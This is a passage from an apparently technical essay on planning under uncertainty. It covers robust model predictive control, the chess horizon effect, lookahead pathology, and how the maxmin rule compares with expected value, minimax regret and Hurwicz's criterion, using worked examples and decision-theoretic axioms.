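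Step 3 of the proof needs a plan that can respond to observations, because there may be no single action that suits every state of C. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) builds responses to disturbances into the plan and proves that if a solution exists at one step, one also exists at the next. *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (2026) extends the argument to a controller that replans only every M steps. The controller's terminal set must suit that slower schedule, and the guarantee then also covers the steps between replans.

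### The price of a safe ending

The requirement rules out plans that would have turned out well but don't reach C in time. Suppose a car can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and its safe set C is standing still on the road. If it plans 3 seconds ahead, it may never exceed 15 metres per second, because at a higher speed it could not stop by the end of the plan. If it plans 4 seconds ahead, the limit rises to 20 metres per second.

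A longer horizon helps here, because any plan that ends in C after n steps can stay in C for another step. Every starting state that works for n steps therefore also works for n + 1, and other states may start to work too. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, describes the two extremes. If the terminal set is a single resting point, the set of workable starting states grows with the horizon. If the terminal set is the largest possible invariant set, the set of workable starting states equals it at any horizon, so extra steps add no safety, though they may still improve the plan.

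The largest set is the best choice if it can be computed. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) describes the computation as algorithmically straightforward for linear systems that follow a fixed controller and don't change over time. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) calls it extremely challenging, "if not impossible", for nonlinear systems. Using resting points instead avoids the computation but can drastically shrink the region from which the controller works, as it does for the car.

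A neural network can learn an approximate safe set from examples. The proof then fails at step 3, because the learned set may contain states from which the agent cannot stay inside it. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) makes this point and describes a common fallback, which is to let a plan end outside the set but penalize it heavily. The controller then always has a plan to follow, and its designers hope it will bring the agent back into the set.

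A terminal set built on the wrong model gives no guarantee either. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) compares three versions of a vehicle controller. The controller never ran out of admissible plans when its terminal set allowed for every model in the permitted range. It ran out 6 times with a larger set computed for one assumed model, and 3 times with no terminal set. These are small counts from one example, so I would not read much into the difference between 6 and 3.

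### When the stopping time is unknown

An agent that knows exactly when scoring stops can delay the damage until just afterwards, as in the plan "stay out for one step, then go in". *Graph Planning with Expected Finite Horizon* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2018) removes that opportunity by letting an adversary choose any probabilities for the stopping time, as long as the average is T. The plan is a path through a graph in which each edge adds a gain or a loss, and the plan is scored by the total at the stopping time.

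In a rough version of one of their examples, going round a loop earns nothing, leaving it earns 1 point once, and every step after that loses 1 point. If the task ends at exactly step 10, the best plan is to stay in the loop until the last step and then leave, for a total of 1. Now suppose the task is equally likely to end at step 5 or step 15, so the average is still 10. The same plan earns 0 in the first case and loses 4 in the second, an average of −2. Staying in the loop forever earns 0 no matter when the task ends.

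Chatterjee and Doyen prove that under an adversarial stopping time there is always a best plan that is stationary, meaning it takes the same edge every time it visits a given point. With a fixed stopping time, the best plan may have to count steps. In their proof, they plot a plan's running total against time and draw the straight line that is as high as possible at time T while staying below the plot, or in some cases the limit of such lines. The line's height at T is the plan's guaranteed value. A loop whose average gain per step is at least the line's slope can repeat forever without lowering that value, and the plan can drop any loop that gains less.

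The adversary also makes the computation easier in one sense. Finding the best stationary plan for a fixed stopping time is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. With the adversary, Chatterjee and Doyen give a polynomial-time algorithm. But their bound grows with the sixteenth power of the number of points in the graph, which is a factor of 10^16 for just ten points, so the result matters more in theory than in practice.

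Their totals are sums, whereas S_n is a minimum, and the proof about stationary plans relies on sums. One of their lemmas holds for any sequence of scores, however: the adversary never needs more than two possible stopping times. So it applies to S_1, S_2, S_3 and so on. In the trap, going in has scores of 6, 6, 6 and then 0 for ever. If the task lasts at least one step and three on average, the adversary's best choice is to stop at step 1 with probability 1/3 and at step 4 with probability 2/3. Going in is then worth 2 on average and staying out is worth 5. With a stopping time fixed at 3, going in won by 6 to 5. It wins against the adversary only if the average is below 1.5 steps. (Averaging gives meaning to the size of the state values, which the maxmin rule otherwise ignores.)

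If the planner knows only the latest possible stopping time, N, it can use S_N, the score at horizon N. Scores never rise as the horizon gets longer, so N is the worst stopping time.

### The horizon effect in chess

Early chess programs had these problems. A program from the early 1970s searched a few plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), scored each final position with a formula, and worked backward, assuming that each side picks its best move. Because these programs scored only the final positions, their method was closer to the last-step score than to S_n.

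Berliner (1973) named the resulting mistakes the Horizon Effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through an example at three plies. White is about to lose a trapped bishop. The program finds that it can push a pawn first, which gives up the pawn but forces a reply. This delays the loss of the bishop beyond the third ply, so the program counts the bishop as safe. On the next move the threat is still there, and the program searches for something else to give up, such as a rook for a bishop. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

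An agent using the maxmin rule with a short horizon can make the same mistake. Suppose its position is worth 5, it will lose 3 at step 3, and it can delay that loss by two steps by giving up 1. With n = 3, accepting the loss scores 2 and delaying it scores 4. Two steps later, the agent faces the same choice from a position worth 4 and delays again. When it can no longer delay, it still loses the 3. Unlike the agent in the corridor, which didn't know about the pit, this agent knows about the loss and gives up value to move it beyond the horizon.

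Berliner also described a positive form, in which a program takes a gain too early. In one of his positions, White can push a pawn towards promotion at once, but Black can then give up a knight to stop it. A slower bishop manoeuvre would let the pawn promote without allowing that sacrifice. The slower win lies beyond the third ply, so the program takes the smaller gain. A worst-state score makes this error less likely, because a gain late in the window cannot raise the minimum.

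Some programs of the time extended the line they had chosen by two more plies to see whether its advantage lasted. Berliner objected that this catches only threats that take one move to carry out. His own program had no fixed depth and continued a line until the position was quiet, applying the same rules at the end of the search as at the beginning. A quiet position partly serves the purpose of a safe set, but there is no proof that it will stay quiet.

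### When deeper search makes choices worse

In all the examples so far, the agent knew the exact value of every state it considered. Chess programs have only estimates. Around 1980, Nau and Beal independently found models in which searching deeper with estimated values leads to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology.

Beal used a deliberately simple model in which every position offers b moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The proportions of won and lost positions are the same at every level. The program misjudges each position with a small probability p, independently of the others. Beal asked how often the program misjudges a position after looking one ply ahead.

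Take b = 2, for which 38 per cent of positions are lost. A position is lost when both moves hand the opponent a win, and misjudging either reply makes it look won, so the error probability is about 2p. Another 47 per cent of positions have exactly one winning move. The program gets these wrong if it misjudges that move, with probability p. In the remaining positions both moves win, and one error does no harm. The average is 0.38 × 2p + 0.47 × p, or about 1.24p, so one ply of search has made the estimate less reliable. The factor grows with the number of moves:

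| Moves per position | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error multiplied per ply by | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.97 | 2.37 | 2.82 |

Searching five plies at b = 2 nearly triples the error rate in Beal's model. Experience showed that deeper search helped chess programs, so Beal concluded that the model lacked something. In a later version, positions with the same parent often had the same value, and deeper search became beneficial.

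Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, tested the same idea on two artificial games. In a P-game, a board has wins and losses scattered over it at random. The players take turns to cut the board into b strips and keep one, until a single square decides the winner. An N-game has the same moves, but its squares are set up so that neighbouring positions tend to be equally strong. In both games the program judges a position by the share of favourable squares left. Nau gave it one winning and one losing move and recorded how often it chose correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. These are the results for games of seven moves with b = 5:

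| Search depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-games | 0.594 | 0.566 | 0.559 | 0.555 | 0.538 | 1.000 |
| N-games | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Each figure comes from 3,200 simulated games, which leaves an uncertainty of about one percentage point. The difference between depths 3 and 4 in the P-games could be due to chance, but the fall from 0.594 to 0.538 is not. At depth 6 the search gets close enough to the end of the game to make no errors. P-games of this length with only two moves per turn showed no pathology, and accuracy rose from 0.762 at depth 1 to 0.811 at depth 5.

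Nau also proved a theorem that explains the fall. If a player has many moves and the rating errors are nearly independent, some move will almost certainly get the highest possible rating, whether or not that rating is correct. Deeper search repeats this at every level until all the moves at the top of the tree have the same rating and the program has to pick one at random. Neither game meets all the theorem's conditions, but P-games, unlike N-games, meet the one about independence.

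Pearl (1981), in *Heuristic Search Theory*, attributed the fault to minimax search taking the minimum of several estimates when it should estimate the minimum. Suppose move A allows two replies, which leave the player with chances of 0.3 and 0.4 of holding a won position, and move B allows two replies, with chances of 0.2 and 0.9. Minimax chooses A because its lower chance is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for B. But against a perfect opponent, the player can win only if both positions after the chosen move are won. If the chances are independent, that probability is 0.12 for A and 0.18 for B, so B is the better move.

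When Nau multiplied probabilities in this way, the pathology disappeared from P-games with two moves per turn. But the program that used this method won at most 55 per cent of its P-games against a minimax program, because winning a game takes a series of good choices and the two programs agreed on most of them. In N-games the method did about as well as minimax.

Pearl's objection also applies to the worst-state score whenever the state values are estimates. Suppose a program wrongly gives the lowest possible value to 1 state in 100, independently. A plan with 10 reachable states will get the lowest score by mistake about 10 per cent of the time, and a plan with 100 reachable states about 63 per cent of the time. Longer horizons usually add reachable states, so when the estimates are poor, a long horizon favours plans that can reach few states, whether or not those states are good.

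Chess programs nonetheless improved with depth. One possible explanation is that chess positions resemble their neighbours, as in N-games. Another is that some lines end early, and the result of a finished game is certain. Nau reports Pearl's finding that in one class of games the error must fall by more than half with each extra level to avoid pathology, but that the pathology vanishes if games can end at random at any level. An experiment in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, originally from 1985) supports this. The same program showed pathology when it detected wins only at the bottom of the tree and none when it detected them at various levels.

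Later work has further narrowed the conditions under which searching deeper leads to worse decisions. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) replaces won and lost positions with a continuous range of values, and finds that a suitable model of the errors is enough to remove this pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarizes a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found the effect strongest with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and few distinct ratings. They did not find it widespread in real games, but it appeared in parts of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah. Zuckerman and colleagues argued in 2018 that any game both players can win should have such parts, and they modified minimax to cut the search short there.

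Searching deeper can lead to worse choices even without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* investigates this effect in a single agent finding routes on maps from commercial computer games. The agent must move quickly, and a deeper search that leads to a worse route also wastes computing time.

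## How the rule compares with expected value and minimax regret

The three rules each give a different answer to the courier's two-step problem. In the table below, each plan is scored only on its final state, and the chance of bad weather is 1 per cent.

| Plan | Good weather | Bad weather | Expected value | Lowest value | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 | 5 |
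| Road | 7 | 4 | 6.97 | 4 | 3 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A courier takes the bridge if she maximizes expected value, waits if she follows the maxmin rule, and takes the road if she minimizes her maximum regret. Regret is a plan's shortfall from the best plan for the weather that comes. In good weather the bridge is best, so the road falls short by 3 and waiting by 5. In bad weather waiting is best, so the bridge falls short by 5 and the road by 1. Minimax regret therefore selects the road, whose largest shortfall is 3, compared with 5 for each of the other plans.

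Expected value favours the bridge when the chance of bad weather is below 3/7 (about 43 per cent), the road when it is between 3/7 and 2/3 (about 67 per cent), and waiting when it is higher. The maxmin courier waits, as an expected-value courier would if they thought bad weather was at least twice as likely as good.

The choice also depends on what the courier scores. If she gives each path its lowest value over both steps, the bridge is worth 6 in good weather and 0 in bad, the road 6 and 4, and waiting 5 in both. At a 1 per cent chance of bad weather, the road has the highest expected value, 5.98 against 5.94 for the bridge. The road and waiting tie for the lowest maximum regret, and waiting is still the maxmin choice.

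The gap between the rules can be wider. Sniedovich's tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin* describes an official choosing how much to spend on protecting a public building from natural disasters. The table gives the total cost (protection plus damage) in millions of dollars under five scenarios. The regrets in the last column follow from those costs.

| Protection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Highest cost | Largest regret |
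| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Under the worst-case rule, the official should buy the very high protection, which has the largest regret of any option. Compared with high protection, it saves 1 million in scenario 5 and costs 6 million more in each of the others. An official who minimizes expected cost would buy it only if scenario 5 had a probability above 6/7. Sniedovich suggests thinking of the extra cost as an insurance premium, which is fair, but nobody has compared that premium with the probability of scenario 5.

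### What each rule needs to know

The maxmin rule needs only an ordering of the states. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, a childcare robot shares out toys using a ranked list of values: each child should get a toy, nobody should take a toy from someone else, and the children should end up with equal numbers. The robot compares two histories by how many of the top-ranked values each satisfies, and goes down the list only to break a tie. This is enough to find a plan's worst history, but calculating a regret or an expected value would also require knowing how much equality is worth relative to toy ownership, which the list doesn't specify.

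Minimax regret depends on how much better one outcome is than another. If crossing the bridge in good weather were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the road's regret in good weather would rise from 3 to 993, and a courier using minimax regret would take the bridge.

In another respect, minimax regret requires less information than the maxmin rule, because it uses only the differences between plans in the same weather. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every good-weather value therefore has no effect on it. Suppose we subtract 6, so that the bridge is worth 4 in good weather and 0 in bad, the road 1 and 4, and waiting −1 and 5. The regrets stay the same and the expected values all fall by the same amount, so the choice under either rule stays the same. The maxmin choice moves from waiting to the road, because the worst case of waiting now comes in good weather. An "ordering of states" for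 the maxmin rule must therefore rank good-weather states against bad-weather ones.

Calculating expected value requires amounts and probabilities, but rough estimates are often enough. The courier does not need to know whether the chance of bad weather is 1 or 10 per cent, since she takes the bridge either way.

### The axioms behind the maxmin rule

Wald gave little argument for his rule. According to Sniedovich, his only stated reason was that minimizing the maximum risk is reasonable when the uncertainty is severe. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, took a different approach and studied rules of this kind through axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable ranking of plans might have to meet. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate the ones that lead to the maxmin rule:

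- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two plans, and the comparisons are consistent: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Symmetry.** Changing the names of the plans or scenarios changes nothing.
- **Domination.** A plan with a higher value in every scenario is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B in a series of tables whose values approach some limit, it is at least as good in the limit.
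- **Row adjunction.** Adding a new plan leaves the ranking of the old ones alone. This axiom is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- **Column duplication.** Adding a scenario with the same values as an existing one changes nothing.
- **Convexity.** If two plans are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is no worse.

Symmetry and column duplication express ignorance of how likely each scenario is. A courier who puts the chance of bad weather at 1 per cent rejects symmetry, since swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would change her choice. If she knew nothing and gave every scenario an equal chance, she would satisfy symmetry but not column duplication. With two scenarios, the road has the highest average, 5.5. Splitting bad weather into rain, snow and fog, with the same values in each, lowers the road's average to 4.75, so she waits instead, even though only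 the description of the weather has changed.

Milnor's proof has three steps, which small tables can illustrate. The values in the tables are utilities, defined so that a fair coin toss between 0 and 8 is worth 4.

1. Only the set of values matters, not which scenario each belongs to. Take two plans worth (3, 7) and (7, 3). Swapping both the plans and the scenarios gives back the same table, so by symmetry the plans must tie. By row adjunction they also tie when other plans are available.
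2. Only the lowest and highest values matter. Plans worth (0, 8) and (8, 0) tie. Duplicate the second scenario, and (0, 8, 8) ties with (8, 0, 0), so it doesn't matter how often each extreme occurs. By domination and continuity, a plan worth 0, 8 and anything in between lies between two plans that tie.
3. The highest value doesn't matter either. Plans worth (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) tie, and a coin toss between them gives (0, 4, 4). By convexity this is at least as good as the originals, so raising the highest value from 4 to 8 added nothing. The same argument reduces 4 to 2, 2 to 1 and so on towards 0.

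After the second step, an agent could still give some weight to the best case, so the conclusion depends on convexity. Anyone who thinks a chance of 8 is worth something in the third step should reject convexity, and the conclusion then no longer follows.

Symmetry also requires that values can be swapped between scenarios. Puppe and Schlag consider plans worth (0, 20) and (1, 10), where the first scenario, say a recession, can yield only 0 or 1, and the second, a boom, can yield only 10, 20 or 25. Under the maxmin rule, the agent chooses the second plan and ignores the boom. But a rule that ignores the recession whenever a boom is possible also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms in this case, and it selects the first plan. Puppe and Schlag prove that, if the ranges of values overlap, adding one more axiom singles out the maxmin rule again.

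The same thing can happen to the worst-state score. If the courier's list also includes an earthquake that leaves her with −100 on the bridge, −99 on the road and −101 at the depot, she now takes the road, and the weather doesn't affect her decision.

### Independence

The extra axiom in Puppe and Schlag's theorem is a weak form of independence. Full independence applies when a lottery decides whether the agent's choice counts or something else happens that the agent cannot affect. Since that other outcome is the same whatever the agent chooses, it should not change the ranking of the plans.

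The maxmin rule breaks this axiom. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the courier may carry out her plan or must run an errand instead. The errand is selling umbrellas, worth 0 in good weather and 10 in bad. If she takes the average over the coin toss within each kind of weather, she gets:

| Option | Good weather | Bad weather | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 5 |
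| Half road, half errand | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Half wait, half errand | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Waiting scores higher than the road when the two are compared on their own, but the road scores higher in the lottery. The errand turns out well in bad weather, so good weather becomes the worst case, and the road does better in good weather. This is partly reasonable, because a person insured against rain can prepare for sunshine.

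If the coin lets her carry out her plan, the errand no longer insures her and she would rather wait, so she has chosen a plan that she will want to abandon. Puppe and Schlag point out that independence can be read as a demand for consistency over time. The maxmin rule satisfies the weak form of the axiom, which allows only errands worth the same in all weathers. Expected value and minimax regret satisfy the full axiom, because mixing in the errand halves every difference between the plans.

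S_n treats the coin toss as one more disturbance instead of averaging over it. Both lotteries then tie with a worst case of 0, which comes from the errand in good weather. In general, mixing in a shared outcome can turn a preference under S_n into a tie but cannot reverse it. This failure is milder, but it still conflicts with the axioms of Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed minimax regret in 1951.

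Savage later proved that an agent whose preferences meet a list of conditions chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility for some set of probabilities. One condition is that when two plans have the same value in some scenario, that value should not affect which plan is better. *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2000) gives an example in which maxmin violates this condition. Under maxmin, a plan worth 2 in one scenario and 3 in another, or (2, 3), beats one worth (1, 3). If the shared 3 is lowered to 1, the plans become (2, 1) and (1, 1), which tie. A maxmin agent is therefore indifferent to improving a poor result in one scenario if it expects an equally poor result in another whatever it does.

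### Plans that nobody chooses

Minimax regret satisfies independence but violates row adjunction, the condition that adding a plan doesn't change how the existing plans rank against each other. For example, the courier might have a fourth plan, a short cut through a gorge, worth 16 in good weather and −5 in bad.

| Plan | Regret in good weather | Regret in bad weather | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
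| Bridge | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Road | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Wait | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Gorge | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the gorge makes her switch from the road to the bridge, even though she rejects the gorge itself. The gorge raises the standard for good weather from 10 to 16, so each of the three old plans now has its larger shortfall in good weather, and the bridge's is the smallest. If a rockfall closed the gorge, she would go back to the road. Anyone who controls the list of plans could therefore steer her choice.

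Under the maxmin rule, the gorge scores −5 and the courier still waits. If she maximized expected value instead, and the chance of bad weather were 1 per cent, she would take the gorge, which has an expected value of 15.79. Her ranking of the other three options would not change.

Adding a plan does not always change the ranking of the others. Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret follows from a set of axioms that includes full independence and a weaker version of row adjunction. Under the weaker version, a new plan must not affect the ranking of the old ones unless it is the sole best plan in some scenario. Adding a plan worth 10 in good weather and −100 in bad would therefore not change the courier's choice of the road.

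It is debatable whether this dependence on the menu is a fault. A shortfall is only meaningful relative to what was possible, and the gorge changes what was possible. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats failures of row adjunction as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity. That makes the effect useful for describing people, but it does little to help a planner whose software generates a few reckless plans along with the sensible ones.

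### Inferring the rule from behaviour

Milnor asked how an agent should choose given a table of values, and Brafman and Tennenholtz reversed the problem by asking whether some table of values would explain an agent's choices. An agent in their model has a finite set of actions, and each of its information states is a set of scenarios it considers possible. Its policy gives an action for every such set. The policy is "maximin representable" if each pair of action and scenario can be assigned a value so that the agent always acts as if it were picking the action with the highest worst-case value.

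For an agent with two actions and no ties, they prove that this is possible exactly when the policy is closed under unions. That means that if the agent takes the same action when it considers the scenarios in U possible and when it considers those in W possible, it also takes that action when it considers everything in U or W possible. Their example is a policy for wearing a sweater. The agent wears it if it knows the weather is cold, or if the weather may be cold or mild, and otherwise leaves it off. The method in their proof gives these values:

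| Action | Cold | Mild | Hot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wear the sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Leave it off | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the weather could be cold or mild, wearing the sweater has a worst case of 2 and leaving it off has a worst case of 1. If the weather could also be hot, the worst case for wearing it is 0. The agent behaves as if being too hot were worse than being too cold.

With more than two actions, the theorem requires the agent's full ranking of actions in each state of information and a further condition called closure under chains. Suppose the agent prefers skiing to walking when it snows, prefers walking to skiing when it rains, and walks when either is possible. It evidently dislikes skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow. Closure under chains requires such comparisons to be transitive. Together, the two conditions are enough for a maximin representation, and every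 agent that ranks actions by their worst case meets both.

Closure under unions rules out weighing scenarios by their probability. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate. He will eat an unmarked bar if it is either Swiss or American, and also if it is either Swiss or French. By closure under unions, he must also eat it if it could be any of the three. If he would eat it whenever it is either Swiss or from one other named country, he must also eat it when it could be from Switzerland or any of fifty other countries. A person who weighed the chances would at some point refuse the bar as the list grew. In an earlier paper, *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, Brafman and Tennenholtz concluded, with some reservations, that maximin is a reasonable criterion. In their later paper, they call closure under unions "somewhat less natural" when the sets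 overlap, as they do for Alex.

They also prove that a policy has a maximin representation exactly when it has a minimax-regret representation. In the sweater table, the two rules agree because the better action in each kind of weather is worth 3. An action's regret is therefore 3 minus its value, so the action with the highest worst-case value also has the smallest worst-case regret. To turn a maximin representation into a minimax-regret one when there are no ties, one can always raise the value of the best action in each scenario to a common top value without changing any choice. To convert in the other direction, one can use the negatives of the regrets as the values.

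So watching an agent choose from a fixed set of actions cannot show which of these rules it follows. One would have to add or remove actions, as with the gorge. Nor can such observations show which scenarios the agent takes seriously. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider an agent that applies maximin only to the most plausible scenarios. Ordinary maximin describes exactly the same behaviour if one gives the implausible scenarios values so high that they are never the worst case.

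The equivalence depends on assigning values to pairs of action and scenario, whereas S_n assigns them to states. The courier's depot is worth 5 in any weather, but its regret is 5 in good weather and 0 in bad, so minus the regret could not serve as a value for the depot. Brafman and Tennenholtz have a separate theorem for values attached to outcomes. It requires that lowering one of a plan's outcomes to match a worse outcome it already has leaves the plan exactly as good as before. The bridge, worth 10 or 0 depending on the weather, would then have to be as good as a plan worth 0 in all weathers. This condition is so close to the maxmin rule that anyone who doubts the rule has little reason to accept the condition.

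### A small chance of death

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that the maximin rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying, and the worst outcome is death in a plane crash. Because that is worse than a poor job, the rule requires the New Yorker to stay, however unlikely the crash and however much better the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, one could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

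He traces the fault to a failure of continuity. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, the flight should become more and more like a safe one, and at some point the better job should win. Under the maxmin rule the chance makes no difference until it reaches exactly zero, and then the decision flips. (Milnor's continuity axiom concerns the values in the table, so the rule can satisfy that axiom and still fail Harsanyi's test.)

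Suppose the poor job is worth 90, the good job in Chicago 100 and death 0. By expected value, flying to Chicago is better than staying if the chance of a crash is below 10 per cent. Even if death is worth −1,000,000, flying is better if the chance is below about 1 in 100,000, and commercial flights are far safer than that. Minimax regret favours staying, as the worst-state rule does, because the regret of staying is 10 if the plane lands safely, while the regret of flying is at least 90 if it crashes.

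Kenneth Arrow had made a related objection in 1951, which Sniedovich quotes. One action pays 100 or 0 depending on which of two hypotheses is true, and another pays 1 either way. Under Wald's rule the agent takes the certain 1, as if nature would choose the hypothesis that was worst for it. Arrow added that no amount of observation would change the choice. Observations can make the worst case less likely, but the rule still counts it as long as it remains possible.

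Harsanyi was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls did not recommend it for every decision. He considered it reasonable when a person has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule secures, and faces alternatives with outcomes that he or she could hardly accept. The New Yorker meets only the last condition, because the chance of a crash is known to be tiny and the better job matters a great deal. The New Yorker therefore should not use the rule under Rawls's conditions, and the example counts only against using it for every decision.

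Harsanyi accepts that the rule sometimes gives sensible answers, but says this happens only where expected utility gives the same answer or one almost as good. We can change the courier's table to fit Rawls's conditions by making the good end of the bridge worth 5.1 instead of 10 and the bad end −1,000 instead of 0, with waiting still worth 5. Waiting then has a higher expected value than the bridge unless the chance of bad weather is below about 1 in 10,000, so Harsanyi seems to be right that the two rules agree here. But a courier who trusts no forecast can't calculate an expected value, and the maxmin rule gives her the answer that almost any forecast would have supported. She has no such support in the original table, because waiting is best there only if the chance of bad weather is above two-thirds.

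Rawls applied the rule to people who must agree on the basic institutions of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Any of them could turn out to be the worst-off person, so under the maxmin rule they judge institutions by how that person fares. Harsanyi thought the consequences unacceptable. In his example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient would recover completely, while the other is also dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. He says this standard gives the antibiotic to the patient with cancer.

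Rawls had warned that counterexamples may only show that a theory is wrong somewhere, as every theory is, and that theories should be judged by which is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi replied that his counterexamples are aimed at the theory's most basic principle, and that comparing two theories requires looking at cases where they disagree. His second point is surely right, and it applies to planning as well. A maxmin planner's long record of good decisions is no evidence for the rule if an expected-value planner would have made the same ones.

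### Weighing the worst case against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in a series of notes for the Cowles Commission in 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The agent chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and scores each plan by

α × (its lowest value) + (1 − α) × (its highest value).

With α = 1 the Hurwicz rule is the maxmin rule, and with α = 0 only the best case counts. The courier's bridge scores 10 − 10α, the road 7 − 3α and waiting 5. She takes the bridge if α is below 3/7, waits if it is above 2/3 and takes the road in between. These are the same thresholds as for the probability of bad weather, because there are only two kinds of weather and no plan does better in bad weather than in good. In larger problems the thresholds can differ, because the Hurwicz score depends only on a plan's best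 and worst outcomes.

The rule meets all of Milnor's axioms for maxmin except convexity, which requires an even mixture of two equally ranked plans to rank at least as high as either one. With α at one half, a plan's score is the average of its best and worst outcomes. Plans worth (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) therefore each score 4, but a coin toss between them, worth (0, 4, 4), scores 2.

Brafman and Tennenholtz found another fault in the Hurwicz rule that the maxmin rule does not share. An agent using it can prefer one plan whichever of two things it learns, but prefer the other plan if it learns nothing. Suppose a traveller with α at one half is choosing between two plans and could face four kinds of weather, two in the dry season and two in the wet.

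| Plan | Dry season | Wet season | Score if dry | Score if wet | Score if season unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0, 9 | 0, 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The traveller chooses A in either season if someone tells her which it is, but B if nobody does. Combining the seasons widens A's range but not B's, because both of B's extremes already occur in the dry season.

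*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) extends the rule by sorting all of a plan's outcomes from worst to best and giving each position its own weight, so an agent can also take account of the second-worst outcome or the middle ones. The weights still reflect the agent's caution, not how likely each event is. The New Yorker with jobs worth 90 and 100 flies to Chicago if α is below 0.1 and stays at home if it is above, whether one plane in ten million crashes or one in two. Someone with only a rough idea of the probabilities can instead score each plan by its lowest expected value over a set of plausible probabilities.

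## Worst cases over models and goals instead of states

Suppose two forecasters put the chance of bad weather at 1 and 10 per cent, and the courier has no reason to trust one over the other. She can work out each plan's expected value under both forecasts and keep the lower figure. If plans are scored on their final states, the bridge is worth 9.9 under the first forecast and 9 under the second, the road 6.97 and 6.7, and waiting 5 under both. The bridge has the highest lower figure, so she takes it. Under the worst-state score she would stay at the depot, because the bridge can end in a state worth 0.

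In symbols, if C is the set of probability models she takes seriously and u is the value of what happens, a plan scores

min over P in C of E_P[u].

The rule now takes the minimum over models, and within each model a bad outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Harsanyi's New Yorker can therefore fly to Chicago for the better job. If the chance of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a million, flying is worth at least 99.9999, while staying is worth 90.

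The courier's caution depends on how high a chance of bad weather she allows for.

| Highest plausible chance | Bridge | Road | Wait | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7 | 5 | Bridge |
| 50% | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | Road |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 5 | Wait |

If C contains every possible distribution, the worst one puts all its weight on the worst outcome, so the minimum over models becomes a minimum over outcomes. S_n is therefore an extreme case of this rule, in which u is the lowest state value along the path and C contains every distribution. A modeller can make either choice without the other. For example, a courier who scores paths by their lowest state but caps the chance of bad weather at 10 per cent gets 5.4 for the bridge, 5.8 for the road and 5 for waiting, and takes the road.

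### Choices that reveal a set of probabilities

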